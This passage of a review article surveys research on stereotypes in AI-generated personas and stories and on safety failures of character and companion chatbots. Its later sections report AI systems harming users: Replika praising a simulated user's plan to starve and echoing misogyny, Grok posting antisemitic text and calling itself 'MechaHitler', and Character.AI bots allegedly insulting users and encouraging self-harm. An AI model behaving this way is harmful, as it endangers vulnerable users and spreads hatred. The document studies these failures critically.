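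Having the model add more detail may make such distortions worse. *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch* (2025) found that simulated opinions became more skewed as the model wrote more of each profile. Adding identities to the prompt also has limits. According to *Large language models simulate intersectional synthetic identities* (2026), a persona with three identities behaved as if it had at most two in at least 90% of cases. A developer who specifies a character's race, religion and class may therefore find that one of them has no effect on the character.

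### Characters who agree about everything

Invented characters can have varied demographics and still behave alike. In *Breaking the Assistant Mold*, Qraitem, Saenko and Plummer (2026) studied characters for games and other virtual worlds. They created 1,000 characters with each of two existing methods, spread over ten settings that ranged from a rural Texas town to a medieval coastal city. GPT-4o then played every character.

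The characters overwhelmingly agreed with moral statements such as "You should not steal things from other people." They also answered nearly every personal question directly, without refusing or changing the subject. Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 3 produced similar results. Qraitem and colleagues attribute this behaviour to training that favours likely continuations and rewards helpfulness. The behaviour may be related to the difficulty that Yi and colleagues found with villains, since a smuggler who disapproves of theft and answers every question is unconvincing.

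The proposed remedy, PersonaWeaver, separates a character's place in the world from the character's behaviour. The model first lists occupations, affiliations and other facts that suit the setting. The program then adds a moral position or a way of reacting, each chosen at random from a fixed list of eight. The options include cheating for personal gain, hesitating, teasing and open hostility. Finally, the model looks for impossible combinations, such as a two-year-old with a job, and repairs them.

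The new characters disagreed more, and sometimes refused or dodged questions. Their replies also varied more in length, punctuation and tone. These results confirm that the models can play more varied characters when a prompt requires it, but don't show that the variety is realistic. The researchers gave the characters moral positions and then tested their morals, so some improvement was almost guaranteed. Whether disagreeing or refusing is realistic also depends on what a character is asked, because most real people would agree that stealing is wrong and would happily name their favourite animal. The eight moral positions were equally likely, so about one villager in eight ignores other people's suffering and cheats whenever cheating benefits them.

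Greater variety can also bring back the output that safety training suppresses. Qraitem and colleagues warn about offensive characters, and *Persona Generators* (2026), which describes another method for creating diverse populations, warns about biased and hostile ones. It suggests filtering the short descriptions that the model later expands into full profiles. This takes less work than filtering finished profiles, but it can't catch a stereotype that the model adds during the expansion.

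### Realistic traits and stereotypes

A developer might object that group traits make characters believable. Many Middle Eastern women wear a hijab, and a Mexican American character with no trace of her background may seem generic. Some users also want such traits. *Stereotypically Yours* (2026), a study of AI companions whose prompts state their race, found that some users expected stereotypes and reacted positively and negatively when the companion did not match them.

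Other readers find stereotyped profiles less believable. In *The Impostor is Among Us* (2025), participants compared ten generated profiles with ten written by specialists in human-computer interaction. They found the generated ones clearer and more informative, but also more stereotypical and more positive, which made them seem unrealistic. Such impressions are weak evidence either way because, as *CoMPosT* points out, people believe stereotypes more readily about groups they have little contact with. Shomir Wilson, who co-wrote *A Tale of Two Identities*, recommends in a Penn State article that developers ask the communities portrayed to check the profiles. Community members can recognise false details but may disagree about which true ones matter.

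Population data provide a firmer test. Gemini made 99.9% of its housekeepers Hispanic, and the average across all four models was about 48 points above the real share, although any one of these profiles would be realistic on its own. Van der Linden and colleagues distinguish a shift from an exaggeration. A model shifts the share of Asian workers if it adds ten points in every occupation. It exaggerates an existing pattern if it turns a real share of 5% into 1% and a real share of 30% into 70%, which is closer to what people mean by a stereotype. The models both shifted and exaggerated the shares of Asian and Hispanic workers.

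Realism also requires variety within the group, which can be measured with entropy:

H = −Σ q log₂ q

where q is the share of each category. For an occupation in which 80% of workers are women, H is about 0.72. If a model makes all of them women, it has identified the majority correctly, but H is 0. The real average for gender across the 41 occupations was 0.66, compared with 0.30 for GPT-4 and 0.15 for Mistral. Entropy is not sufficient by itself, because Gemini's racial variety was almost exactly right (1.26 compared with 1.32) while its shares for individual groups were far off.

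Labour statistics don't measure personality or the way people talk about themselves. The best comparison for those traits is with texts that real members of the group wrote from the same instructions. If 30% of the real writers mention their heritage and 90% of the generated characters do, the model is exaggerating. It also matters whether the trait appears when it is irrelevant to the topic, as in CoMPosT's example of computers, and whether it persists once the profile includes a job, a family and a history that ought to matter more.

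A developer may not want a set of profiles that matches real statistics. In the occupations that van der Linden and colleagues could compare, American men typically earned about $7,600 a year more than women, while three of the four models usually gave both the same salary. A developer simulating a labour survey needs to reproduce that gap, but one making a children's game does not. There are no official statistics for an invented kingdom, so its developer must decide how many of the blacksmiths should be women before anyone can check the model's output.

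## Stereotypes in generated stories

A model can stereotype a character in more ways in a story than in a profile, because it also decides what goes wrong, who helps and who solves the problem. It can describe a grandfather only with affection and still have his granddaughter make every decision for him. The word statistics that researchers use on profiles would miss much of this stereotyping.

Audits of generated stories go back at least to Lucy and Bamman (2021), who examined stories by OpenAI's GPT-3. *Despite her age, Margaret was eager to make a change* (Sojib, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) summarises their finding that the stories tied female characters to family and appearance and gave them less power than male characters. It also cites Shieh and colleagues, who used prompts that specified no identity and found that models often left minority groups out of the stories or gave them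 subordinate roles.

Later audits use one of these two approaches. Some specify a trait, such as the character's religion, and record what else the model adds, while others leave the trait open and record what kind of character the model chooses.

### One fixed trait per story

*StereoTales* (Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues, 2026), from the AI testing company Giskard, is the largest audit of the first type. It collected about 650,000 stories from 23 models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each prompt gave the main character one of 79 traits and one of 36 situations, such as playing chess, taking a blood test or going to jail. The traits covered 19 attributes, including age, gender, religion, income and professional field. Native speakers translated everything into ten languages, and each model wrote 2,844 stories (79 × 36) of about 200 words in each language.

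The prompt also included an instruction to reveal many details about the character's background, such as ethnicity, religion, politics and immigration status. This instruction makes hidden assumptions measurable, but few people ask for stories this way. An ordinary 200-word story would mention fewer of these details, so readers would encounter the same associations less often.

Three small language models then read each story and chose a value for every attribute from the fixed list, or "unknown" if the story gave no evidence, and the majority answer was used. The models were instructed not to infer one trait from another, such as concluding from a woman's age that she was married. Such inferences would create the stereotypes that the extraction is supposed to detect, for example by labeling every nurse a woman.

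The researchers checked the extracted values by hand for 30 stories in English and French and agreed with 86.5% of them. In 8.7% of cases the extractor returned "unknown" where a person found an answer, and in 4.8% it returned a different answer. The error rate is acceptable for finding broad patterns, but nobody checked the other eight languages.

### Significance and lift

For each model and each pair of attributes, the researchers counted how often the values occurred together. They used Fisher's exact test to check whether the second attribute depended on the first, and dropped pairs with only a weak connection. They then ran a separate test on each combination of values, such as non-binary characters working in the arts, with stricter thresholds because there were so many tests.

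A combination also had to be common enough to matter. The measure for this is called lift:

Lift(a, b) = P(B = b | A = a) ÷ P(B = b)

The numerator is the share of characters with trait b among those the prompt gave trait a. The denominator is the share with trait b among all characters in the comparison.

Suppose a model writes 360 stories about men, 360 about women and 360 about non-binary people. It gives jobs in the arts to 40 of the men, 50 of the women and 180 of the non-binary characters. That makes 270 artists among 1,080 characters, or 25%, while the share among non-binary characters is 50%:

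Lift = 0.50 ÷ 0.25 = 2

This combination just passes, because the researchers kept only those with a lift of at least 2.

The threshold is harder to reach for some attributes than others because the denominator includes the group's own stories. With three equally common genders, lift can't exceed 3, even if every artist is non-binary, whereas with 11 regions of origin it can reach 11. Women would pass the threshold for office support jobs only if they held at least two thirds of those jobs across the three sets of stories. This may be one reason only three of the 23 models showed that familiar stereotype.

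### Harmful associations in every model

The procedure found 1,580 distinct associations, most of them unremarkable, such as the one between being over 65 and being retired. To identify the harmful ones, Le Jeune and colleagues recruited 247 people in the United Kingdom. Each person rated 50 associations on a five-point scale for whether they reinforced a harmful stereotype. About eight people rated each association, which counted as harmful if its median rating was 4 or higher.

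About 15% of the associations were harmful. Every model had some of them, from 20 in MiniMax M2.5 to 45 in Gemini 3 Flash, alongside roughly 200 harmless associations. All 23 models placed non-binary characters disproportionately in the arts and linked low income to little education. When the prompt specified only that a character worked in business, finance or law, 12 models made that character Jewish at least twice as often as characters in general.

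These counts are rough because the raters judged associations without seeing the stories. For example, the link between unemployment and homelessness counts as harmful, while the link between being a child and being homeless got one of the most harmless ratings. The portrayal of a particular character could also be better or worse than the rating suggests. A story about a farmer who can't read, for instance, may treat him with respect.

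The median number of harmful associations was similar across model sizes, at 34 for small models, 30 for medium ones and 33 for large ones. Models that users ranked higher on a public leaderboard tended to have slightly more (a correlation of 0.48 across 21 models). That is too few models to show that better models stereotype more, but there is no sign that the problem was going away as models improved.

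About a quarter of the harmful associations appeared in at least half of the models. Le Jeune and colleagues take this as evidence of a common origin in training data and alignment methods. That explanation seems more likely than 23 separate mistakes.

The same models also rated how harmful the associations were. Their average ratings correlated with the human ones at 0.62, but they gave lower harm ratings than people did for associations involving age, religion, immigration, education or income, and higher ones for those involving gender. The differences are small, at most about a third of a point. But education and income are among the attributes with the most harmful associations, so a model that checks its own stories may be most lenient about the attributes it most often stereotypes harmfully.

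### Stereotypes that change with the language

A model that avoids a stereotype in English may still produce it in Italian. For a given model, roughly half of the harmful associations appeared in at most two of the ten languages. The link between rural living and illiteracy, for instance, appeared almost only in languages that the researchers connect with developing countries. Other associations, such as that between women and office support work, appeared in all ten languages.

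The language of the prompt also changes where the characters come from. Among characters with an identifiable origin, 84% of those in Hindi stories were South Asian and 80% of those in Portuguese stories were Latin American. English stories had more characters from Latin America (37%) than from North America (33%).

Le Jeune and colleagues predicted that, in each language, models would produce more harmful associations about minorities in that language's speaker community. The evidence is more mixed than their description of models as "cultural chameleons" suggests. Of the 26 comparisons with enough data, seven showed the predicted increase, including those for Latin Americans in English and people from sub-Saharan Africa in French. Four showed a decrease, and 15 showed no clear difference.

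Three of the four decreases concerned Christians, who are a minority among speakers of Arabic, Hindi and Chinese. In English stories, 78% of Christian protagonists had low incomes and 46% came from Latin America. The harmful associations linked them to poor schooling and illiteracy because they were often portrayed as poor immigrants, and had little to do with religion. In the other three languages, Christian characters were mostly locals without these disadvantages. An association between two traits can therefore be due mainly to a third, and the method can't separate their effects.

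The UK raters may also have missed insults that readers in Cairo or Kyiv would recognise, so the counts for languages other than English are probably too low.

### Asking for fairness and forbidding stereotypes

Le Jeune and colleagues tried telling the model not to stereotype, using 3,555 prompts in three versions. The first had no fairness instruction, the second asked for a story "with a focus on fairness and objectivity", and the third told the model to make sure that its story was unbiased and did not "propagate or rely on stereotypes".

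| Instruction | All associations | Harmful associations |
|---|---|---|
| None | 393 | 94 |
| Be fair and objective | 379 | 94 |
| Don't use stereotypes | 327 | 81 |

The request for fairness made no measurable difference. The ban reduced associations of all kinds by 17%, which is unlikely to be due to chance. It reduced the harmful ones by 14%, but that drop is no longer statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. Even if the drop is real, 81 of the 94 harmful associations remained.

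The paper's main text describes the fairness version as encouraging diverse and inclusive characters, but the wording of that version never mentions diversity. The experiment therefore didn't test whether asking for diverse characters would help. A ban has the advantage of naming the fault, while "fairness and objectivity" is an odd request for a short story and gives little indication of what to change.

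### Why multiple-choice tests miss this

Models that stereotype in stories can score almost perfectly on standard bias tests. In BBQ, one of the best known, a model might have to identify which of two people did something wrong, and "unknown" is the right answer if the text doesn't contain that information. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 99.7% on BBQ, but its stories in *StereoTales* had 38 harmful associations, the most of the three Anthropic models tested.

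The results are compatible because the tasks are different. BBQ rewards a model for declining to guess, and a model can learn to do that whenever a question mentions two social groups. A model writing a story can't decline in this way, because it has to give a character some job and some kind of home. A single story also can't be marked wrong like a test answer, because the associations in *StereoTales* are biases that show up only across many stories.

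In *Redirected, Not Removed*, Kumar, Gupta and colleagues (2026) at the company Enkrypt AI tested how much stereotyping depends on the task. They gave seven models about 45,000 prompts on nine types of bias, including caste, accent and social class. The seven tasks ranged from open decisions about who should lead a team to filling in blanks and continuing a story. Their stereotype score is the number of stereotypical choices divided by the number of prompts the model answered, so refusals don't count.

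In Kumar and colleagues' opening example, a model refuses to say whether a Brahmin or a Chamar (a member of a historically oppressed caste) should lead a temple committee. When asked to fill the blank in a sentence about someone "considered pure and sacred", it picks the Brahmin. They conclude that safety training suppresses stereotypes in obvious tests but not in indirect ones.

The paper's numbers support only part of this conclusion. GPT-5.4-mini refused 23% of the decision questions but chose the stereotype every time it answered, for a score of 1.00. On the less obvious task of completing sentences, it refused only 1.6% of the time and its score fell to 0.57, close to the neutral value of 0.5. So in the paper's main example, the more obvious test produced the more stereotyped answers. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.16 when judging which of two scenarios was more plausible, so it usually chose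 against the stereotype. It is safer to conclude that a model's score on one task is a poor guide to its behaviour on another, which may be more or less stereotyped.

The refusals in the fill-in-the-blank task were more consistent. Averaged over the models, 8.7% of prompts that attached a negative description to a caste led to a refusal, compared with 1.0% of those with a positive one. For race, the figures were 13.6% and 3.4%. The models answered most prompts of both kinds, but they refused more often to call one group dirty than to call another pure, although both statements support the same hierarchy.

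### Bedtime stories for sons and daughters

Some story prompts specify a trait of the listener. In *Once Upon a Bias*, Muthukumarana, Godaliyadda and colleagues (2026) had 16 models write English bedtime stories of 100 to 200 words for a son or a daughter. The prompts also varied the storyteller (12 roles, such as mother, uncle or family doctor) and the family's country of origin (35 countries). Each model wrote five stories per combination, for a total of 67,200, of which 62,873 were usable.

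The researchers counted words from published psychological dictionaries. Agency words concern pursuing goals and asserting oneself, while communion words concern warmth and connection with others. After adjustment for model, country and storyteller, the differences were:

| Type of word | Stories for sons compared with stories for daughters |
|---|---|
| Agency | +8.5% |
| Communion | −6.7% |
| High ability | +13.0% |
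| High assertiveness | +18.9% |
| High sociability | −14.4% |

Career words were more than twice as common in stories for sons, but there were only 320 of them in the whole collection.

The balance between agency and communion shifted towards agency for sons in all 15 models with enough usable stories, although in one model the shift was too small to be certain. Averaged over the models, the shift was in the same direction for every storyteller and every country.

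The difference is also too small for a parent to notice in any one story. Agency words rose from 32.1 to 34.9 per thousand, which is less than half a word in a 150-word story.

Word counts may not capture what the characters do. Three people read 50 matched pairs of stories and judged which story in each pair emphasized each quality more. They agreed well with each other, but their judgements clearly matched the word counts only for communion (a correlation of 0.67). For agency, the correlation was 0.25, which is not clearly different from zero. A story for a son may contain more words like "bold" without having a bolder hero. The hero may not be a boy either, because the prompt gave only the listener's gender.

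The researchers could also easily read the listener's gender from the activations of a small Llama model. But swapping the "son" and "daughter" activations changed the stories no more reliably than random changes of the same size. Some of the role directions in earlier experiments had similarly little effect.

### Older characters and who helps them

Sojib and colleagues asked for fewer but longer stories and read many of them closely. They had Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5 and Llama 3.1 70B write 500-word stories "for" an older adult, a younger adult or simply a person, on 22 everyday subjects such as online banking, making friends and career growth. Each model answered each request three times, producing 594 stories in total. A fourth model, Claude Opus 5.5, recorded the protagonist's age, who solved the central problem and who helped.

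When the prompt gave no age, the median protagonist was 30. Only 6% were between 40 and 59, and all 15 protagonists aged 60 or over came from Gemini. When the prompt asked for an older adult, the median age was 72, so very few protagonists in the collection were middle-aged. Gemini also named 64 of its 66 older protagonists Arthur.

The researchers distinguish two forms of ageism. Hostile ageism means seeing old people as a burden or resenting them for using resources that supposedly should go to the young. Benevolent ageism means being affectionate towards old people but treating them as incapable, for example by making decisions for them. Most of the cases that Sojib and colleagues quote are benevolent. In one story, a daughter renovates her father's home and tells him, "It's for your safety, Dad". In another, a refrigerator locks its protein drawer to protect the owner.

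Younger characters helped the protagonist in about 55% of the stories about older adults, while people of the protagonist's own age helped in only 8%. Older protagonists solved the central problem themselves in 46% of their stories, compared with 57% for younger protagonists, but a difference of that size could be due to chance. The evidence for stereotyping is therefore stronger in who helps older protagonists than in whether they solve the problem themselves.

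Praise can also rest on a stereotype. The sentence "Despite her age, Margaret was eager to make a change" compliments Margaret but implies that eagerness is unusual at her age. Sojib and colleagues found similar surprise in stories about older people who learn photography or win an award for innovation.

Some of these passages can be read another way. The story in which an older woman surrounded by automated systems feels like "a guest in her own life" may be criticising overprotective technology, not endorsing it. The wording of the request is another weakness, since a story "for an older adult" could mean one for an older reader. A writer who expects that reader to be nervous about online banking may reasonably include a patient grandson.

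### Animals and other characters of unstated gender

In stories about talking animals, nothing in the prompt or in labour statistics suggests a gender. In *Neutrality Bites*, Finkley, Li and Walsh (2026) had six models continue a line in which an animal says it must go somewhere. They used seven animals, four destinations and up to three randomness settings, and repeated each combination 50 times, for a total of 23,800 very short stories. They then recorded which pronouns referred to the animal.

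An earlier survey had given 1,327 people nearly the same line, always with a river as the destination:

| Who continued the story | "It", "they" or no pronoun | Masculine | Feminine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six models, all destinations | 57.2% | 40.6% | 2.2% |
| Six models, river only | 65.6% | 31.6% | 2.8% |
| People, river only | 46.7% | 39.8% | 13.4% |

The models made the animal male in 9,673 stories and female in 513. Only eight of the 3,400 bears were female. GPT-5.1 used masculine pronouns in 65% of its stories and OLMo 3, a small open model, in less than 12%, but no model used feminine pronouns in more than 4%.

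Finkley and colleagues report that people chose a female animal six times as often as the models did, or nearly five times as often when both had the same destination. The models used masculine pronouns less often than people did in the river stories, but their stories had almost no female characters. When people gave the animal a gender, they made it male about 75% of the time, while the models did so about 92% of the time. The people were readers of an online magazine who chose to take part, so other groups might answer differently.

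The researchers suspect that developers trained the models to prefer neutral language as a protection against bias. This is possible, but "it" is also the usual English pronoun for an animal, and nearly half of the people avoided gender too. Either way, as the researchers point out, these models would score well on a check that counts neutral pronouns as a success, even though a child who read 100 of their stories would meet about 41 male animals and two female ones.

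Older models showed a similar, though weaker, preference in stories without a specified character. In *Investigating Gender Bias in LLM-Generated Stories via Psychological Stereotypes*, Masoudian, Escobedo and colleagues (2025) collected about 148,000 simple children's stories from five models. They measured the gap between the male and female shares of all gendered words, including names. With no further instructions, the gap in GPT-4o's stories was 0.43, meaning about 72% of these words were male. Three other models had similar gaps, and the weakest model, a small version of DeepSeek-R1, was nearly balanced.

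The researchers then told the models to include a personality trait. The male share in GPT-4o's stories fell to about 61% with traits that psychologists link to stereotypes of women, such as empathy, and rose to about 76% with traits linked to stereotypes of men, such as assertiveness. Asking for a story about an assertive child therefore makes a boy more likely, even if the request doesn't mention gender. Larger models followed these stereotypes more closely than smaller ones from the same family.

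### Effects on readers

None of these studies measured how the stories affect readers. Muthukumarana and colleagues state that their results do not establish that the stories harm children psychologically or that models stereotype more than human authors do. Finkley and colleagues leave the question of effects on readers to later work.

There is reason to expect some effect, since research cited by Sojib and colleagues found that people absorb stereotypes about old age as children and later apply them to themselves. But children also pick up such ideas from relatives, television and printed books, and the contribution of generated stories could be negligible or substantial. A difference of half a word per bedtime story might add up over a thousand evenings, or it might have no noticeable effect given everything else a child hears.

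An experiment could settle this better than another audit. Researchers could randomly give some families ordinary generated stories and others a balanced set, then ask the children several months later which activities and jobs they think are for them. They would also need a third group to read books by human authors, because a slightly stereotyped generated story may replace a more stereotyped printed one. Of these audits, only the animal study compared models with people on nearly the same task, and even there the people wrote three sentences for a survey, not a book for children.

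The audits also depend on prompts that researchers wrote. A parent is likely to ask for something specific, such as a story about a daughter who loves volcanoes and is afraid of the dark, which leaves the model less to invent. Researchers don't know how much of the bias remains with such requests, and finding out would require stories that families have requested.

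## What has been observed on public character and companion services

On public character services such as Character.AI and JanitorAI, users invent most of the characters and publish them for others to talk to. A single platform may offer hundreds of thousands of characters. The company running it chooses the model, adds its own instructions and filters, and often discloses little about them. Researchers therefore can't change one factor at a time, as they do in laboratory experiments with persona prompts, but they can test the products and characters that people use.

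### Sixteen platforms and 5,000 questions

In *Benchmarking and Understanding Safety Risks in AI Character Platforms* (2026), Wei, Zhang and Tyson asked characters on 16 popular platforms the same 5,000 questions. They took the questions from SALAD-Bench, a collection that sorts harmful requests and loaded questions into 16 categories, including toxic content, defamation, fraud and illegal activities. They chose the harder questions but added no tricks to defeat safeguards.

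In one study, researchers selected the 100 most popular characters and 100 random others on each platform. They divided 5,000 questions at random among the popular characters, 50 each, and did the same with the random ones. Each platform's characters therefore answered the full set twice, and the researchers collected 160,000 answers from 3,200 characters in total.

The researchers started a new chat for each question. They asked each question twice in a row because some platforms cut long replies short and some characters always open with a fixed line. They then joined the two replies, and a language model called MD-Judge rated the combined reply from 1 to 5. A rating of 3 or more counted as unsafe.

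The 16 platforms gave unsafe answers to 65.1% of the questions on average, compared with 17.7% for ten ordinary models, which included GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Rates ranged from just under 39% for LoveScape, still well above every ordinary model, to 80% for Joyland. Character.AI had the third-lowest rate. The questions were chosen to provoke harm, so these results don't show that two thirds of ordinary conversations on the platforms are unsafe.

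The researchers also labelled 500 answers to check the judge. Their published accuracy figures imply that they considered 276 of these unsafe, of which MD-Judge flagged 244, and 224 safe, of which it wrongly flagged 42, or 19%. For the platforms, the two kinds of error nearly cancel out. But if MD-Judge wrongly flagged 19% of every model's safe answers, a perfectly safe model would score 19%, which is more than the ordinary models' average of 17.7%. It must therefore wrongly flag a smaller share of the ordinary models' safe answers, although some of the 17.7% probably consists of false positives too.

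### Toxic content and unfair representation

Two of the 16 categories, toxic content and unfair representation, correspond to toxicity and social bias. Toxic content was the platforms' fourth-worst category, after security threats, manipulation and illegal activities. The median platform did somewhat better on unfair representation, giving unsafe answers to about 60% of the questions, but the gap with ordinary models was especially large in this category because their rate of unsafe answers was close to zero.

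Characters sometimes produced a kind of harmful content that the question had not asked for, such as an insult in reply to a question about fraud. On the platforms, 7.7% of these mismatched answers were toxic and 1% contained unfair representation, compared with 3.2% and 0.3% for the ordinary models. Unprompted abuse was much more common than unprompted prejudice, although a test that rates one answer at a time can't detect bias that shows up only across many answers.

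### Which characters gave unsafe answers

To compare characters from different platforms, Wei and colleagues subtracted the platform's score from the character's:

normalised score = character's unsafe share − platform's unsafe share

A character with 75% unsafe answers on a platform that averages 65% gets a score of +0.10. Gemini 2.5 Flash labelled each character's traits from the public profile, and the researchers agreed with its labels for 96 of the 100 characters they checked. These are the averages for some of the traits:

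| Trait | Average normalised score |
|---|---|
| Villain or member of a criminal group | above +0.15 |
| Cruel, vain or corrupt | about +0.13 |
| Enemy of the user | +0.08 |
| Dislikes the user | +0.05 |
| Friend of the user | −0.04 |
| Humble, optimistic or diplomatic | about −0.10 |
| Child | −0.10 |

Race made no significant difference to the overall score, and male, female and nonbinary characters scored similarly. This agrees with the laboratory finding that toxicity depends mostly on whether a description implies hostility. Overweight characters scored 0.05 above their platform's average and weak ones 0.08 below it, for reasons that are less clear. The model may associate size with threat, or users may give large characters more violent personalities.

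The choice of platform mattered more than personality. Cruel and humble characters differed by about 0.23, while Joyland and LoveScape differed by about 0.41.

Popular characters were less safe than randomly chosen ones on 13 of the 16 platforms, and the difference was statistically significant on eight of those 13. Wei and colleagues suspect that stricter safeguards would make popular characters less appealing, which gives companies a reason not to adopt them. Another possible explanation is that users like talking to villainous characters.

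Users want some of the unsafe answers they get. The researchers write that a world of inoffensive characters would lack depth, and that they do not want to eliminate all unsafe conversations. A user who picks an enemy character expects insults, but may not expect it to disparage an ethnic group or give usable advice on fraud. Characters who disliked the user scored higher on unfair representation as well as on toxicity.

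### How well the platforms' own safeguards worked

Many platforms label some characters as adult and let users hide them. Characters that were not supposed to produce adult content still gave unsafe answers to 46% of the questions about adult content. On all nine platforms that had both kinds of character, the adult ones were less safe across the full set of questions, and the difference was significant on five.

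Refusals were uncommon, making up 28% of the safe answers on JanitorAI and a smaller share on every other platform, compared with up to 40% for the ordinary models. The researchers counted messages that a platform had blocked or withdrawn as refusals, so effective output filters should have raised these figures. But they identified other refusals by phrases such as "I'm sorry" and "As an AI". This method would miss refusals made in character, such as an innkeeper answering a dangerous question with "Get out of my tavern", so the true rate is probably higher.

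A platform could also try to identify risky characters before anyone talks to them. Wei and colleagues trained several models to do this from a character's traits, popularity and adult label. They counted characters as unsafe if their score was at least one standard deviation above the mean, and as safe if it was below the mean. The best model achieved an F1 score of 0.81, where

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

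Precision is the share of flagged characters that are unsafe, and recall is the share of unsafe characters that the model flags. The best F1 score was 0.70 for toxic content alone and 0.72 for unfair representation.

These last two figures are less impressive than they look. In a test set with equal numbers of safe and unsafe characters, flagging every character as unsafe would give a precision of 0.5, a recall of 1 and an F1 score of 0.67. If unsafe characters were rarer in the test set, flagging them all would score lower and the models' results would be more impressive. The data may partly explain the weak results, since 50 questions spread over 16 categories leave about three per category for each character, which is too few to tell reliably how prejudiced a character is.

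The overall score of 0.81 is more reliable, but Wei and colleagues left out every character between the two thresholds. If the scores follow a bell curve, that is about a third of all characters, and a real platform would have to classify them too. They propose using the predictions for search settings, specific warnings on profiles, and advice to people creating a character. A wrong prediction would do limited damage in these uses because nothing is deleted.

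### Why the cause is hard to identify

The gap between 65.1% and 17.7% is too large to attribute to the judge, but it has several other possible explanations. Many platforms fine-tune their models for role-play and for fewer restrictions, and laboratory experiments have shown that fine-tuning on a character's lines can weaken refusals. The persona prompt, weak filters, or a less safe underlying model may also contribute. Platforms also differ in who writes their characters, and one that attracts people who enjoy cruel characters will look worse than a competitor even if both use the same model.

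An outsider can't separate these causes, but the company that runs a service could by testing the same character on the same model with and without its instructions, fine-tuning and filters.

### Harm from warm agreement

Single questions also reveal little about how a character responds as a conversation develops. Juneja and Lomidze (2026), in *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations*, studied this with nine simulated users, mainly on the companion app Replika. Eight of the users were a man and a woman with each of four conditions: depression, an anxiety disorder, post-traumatic stress disorder and an eating disorder. The ninth was a man who identified as an incel, a member of an online subculture that blames women for its members' lack of partners. A clinical psychologist picked the most suitable descriptions of the users, and Gemini 2.5 Flash played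 them.

Each simulated user spent 40 exchanges getting to know the companion, then raised nine risky subjects in conversations of about 15 exchanges each. GPT-5 labelled a reply as harmful if it encouraged or normalised something dangerous or reinforced a harmful belief. Its labels matched the researchers' own for 86.8% of the 250 replies they checked.

By this measure, 15.2% of Replika's 1,674 replies were harmful. The breakdown by user implies a slightly lower figure, 237 replies or 14.2%. In 235 of those 237, Replika was supporting the user or mirroring what the user had said. These two kinds of reply accounted for most of the harm partly because they made up 91% of all replies, but they were also harmful more often, about 15% of the time, compared with about 1% for replies that stayed neutral, changed the subject or set a boundary.

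When a simulated user with an eating disorder planned to go without food, Replika praised the user's self-awareness and promised to help with the plan. When a simulated incel expressed resentment of women, Replika answered that women never consider how their choices affect "guys like you". The second reply expresses prejudice against women in a sympathetic tone. Neither reply contains a rude word, so a toxicity classifier would probably pass both.

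Hostility was not one of the four types used to label Replika's replies, so the labels can't show that hostile replies were rare. A separate emotion classifier, which provides better evidence, detected curiosity in 40% of Replika's replies and caring in 21%, but anger, annoyance and disgust in less than 1% each.

The results for the incel user are based on very few replies. The share of harmful replies was 31.2% when he described violent fantasies, 18.8% when he wanted to organise other men and zero when he blamed women for ignoring men like him. The first two percentages match five and three replies out of 16. Replika set boundaries in almost 10% of its replies to him, more often than with any other user.

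Juneja and Lomidze repeated the test on Character.AI, where 35.7% of 1,586 replies were harmful, more than twice the rate on Replika. When a user announced a risky plan and the character responded supportively, the reply was harmful 60% of the time. The researchers tested only two characters, a boyfriend and a girlfriend, and avoided any with names such as "Toxic Girlfriend". Other characters could be more or less harmful, so the comparison with Replika may not hold for Character.AI as a whole. The simulated users were also designed to bring up dangerous subjects, which most real users do less often.

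### Grok in July 2025

Mirroring can also produce openly hateful text if the user's words are hateful. Grok, xAI's general chatbot, replies to public posts on the social network X. On 8 July 2025 it published antisemitic remarks, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler".

Four days later, xAI publicly apologised and blamed a change to Grok's instructions that was active for 16 hours. The underlying language model had not changed. The company said it had tested the instructions piece by piece to find the lines responsible. One told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Others told it to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and to reply like a human and be engaging. According to xAI, these lines made Grok put engaging replies ahead of its values and repeat hate speech already in the thread.

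None of the lines mentions Jews or any other group. An instruction about tone was apparently enough to produce toxic output when some of the posts Grok was answering were extremist. xAI had an obvious interest in blaming a few lines of text, and it did not publish its test results. Its account is still the most direct evidence about cause from any public service, because xAI could change the instructions and keep everything else the same.

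### Characters built to be hateful

Some users create characters to express or receive hatred. Graphika, a company that studies online networks, searched Character.AI, SpicyChat, Chub AI, CrushOn.AI and JanitorAI for such characters at the end of January 2025 for its report *Character Flaws*. No platform had more than 50 hateful or violent extremist characters, out of tens or hundreds of thousands. Fifty in 100,000 would be 0.05%.

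The characters included real mass shooters, historical extremists, fictional followers of violent ideologies, and racist or antisemitic stereotypes. Across the five platforms, the analysts found six versions of Adolf Hitler and nearly a dozen of Luigi Mangione, who is accused of killing an American health insurance executive. They also found about a dozen dehumanising portrayals of Black or Jewish people, including at least three of George Floyd, the Black man whose killing by a police officer led to worldwide protests in 2020.

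These character counts are minimums, because a keyword search finds only characters whose listings match the chosen words. They also don't measure how many people talk to those characters.

Graphika believes that the dehumanising characters were meant for users to abuse. In such a conversation, most of the hateful text may come from the user, and a filter that checks only the character's replies would miss it. Deleting all the characters that Graphika counted would leave most of the unsafe answers that Wei and colleagues measured, since even ordinary characters on the same five platforms commonly gave them.

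### Character.AI's lawsuits and sale

Some complaints about Character.AI describe hostile language from its chatbots. Kentucky's attorney general sued the company in January 2026 and filed an unredacted version of the lawsuit in October. According to a Reuters report, *Character.AI chatbots encouraged users to cut and starve themselves, Kentucky alleges* (Horwitz, 2026), the filing alleges that in 2025 a chatbot called a user who felt bad about their appearance "ugly as hell" and "a whale". Another allegedly encouraged someone who was considering self-harm. In a 2025 email to the company, a user reported that a chatbot had turned aggressive and mocked them for having a mental illness.

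These are allegations, and a transcript doesn't show how the user had set up the scene or how many harmless conversations the same character had. The company did not immediately respond to Reuters, but has said that it prioritises its users' safety. Families also sued the company, according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*. In January 2026 it settled one lawsuit brought by the mother of a 14-year-old boy who had killed himself, so no court will rule in that case on what the chatbot did.

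In *We Investigated Character.AI and Found a Horror Show. Now It's Bankrupt*, the journalist Harrison Dupré (2026) describes characters whose profiles advertised skills in suicide prevention but who romanticised suicide in conversation. The article is strongly critical of the company and doesn't estimate how common such characters were. Checking profiles is not enough to catch characters like these, because a moderator who read only their profiles would have had little reason to remove them.

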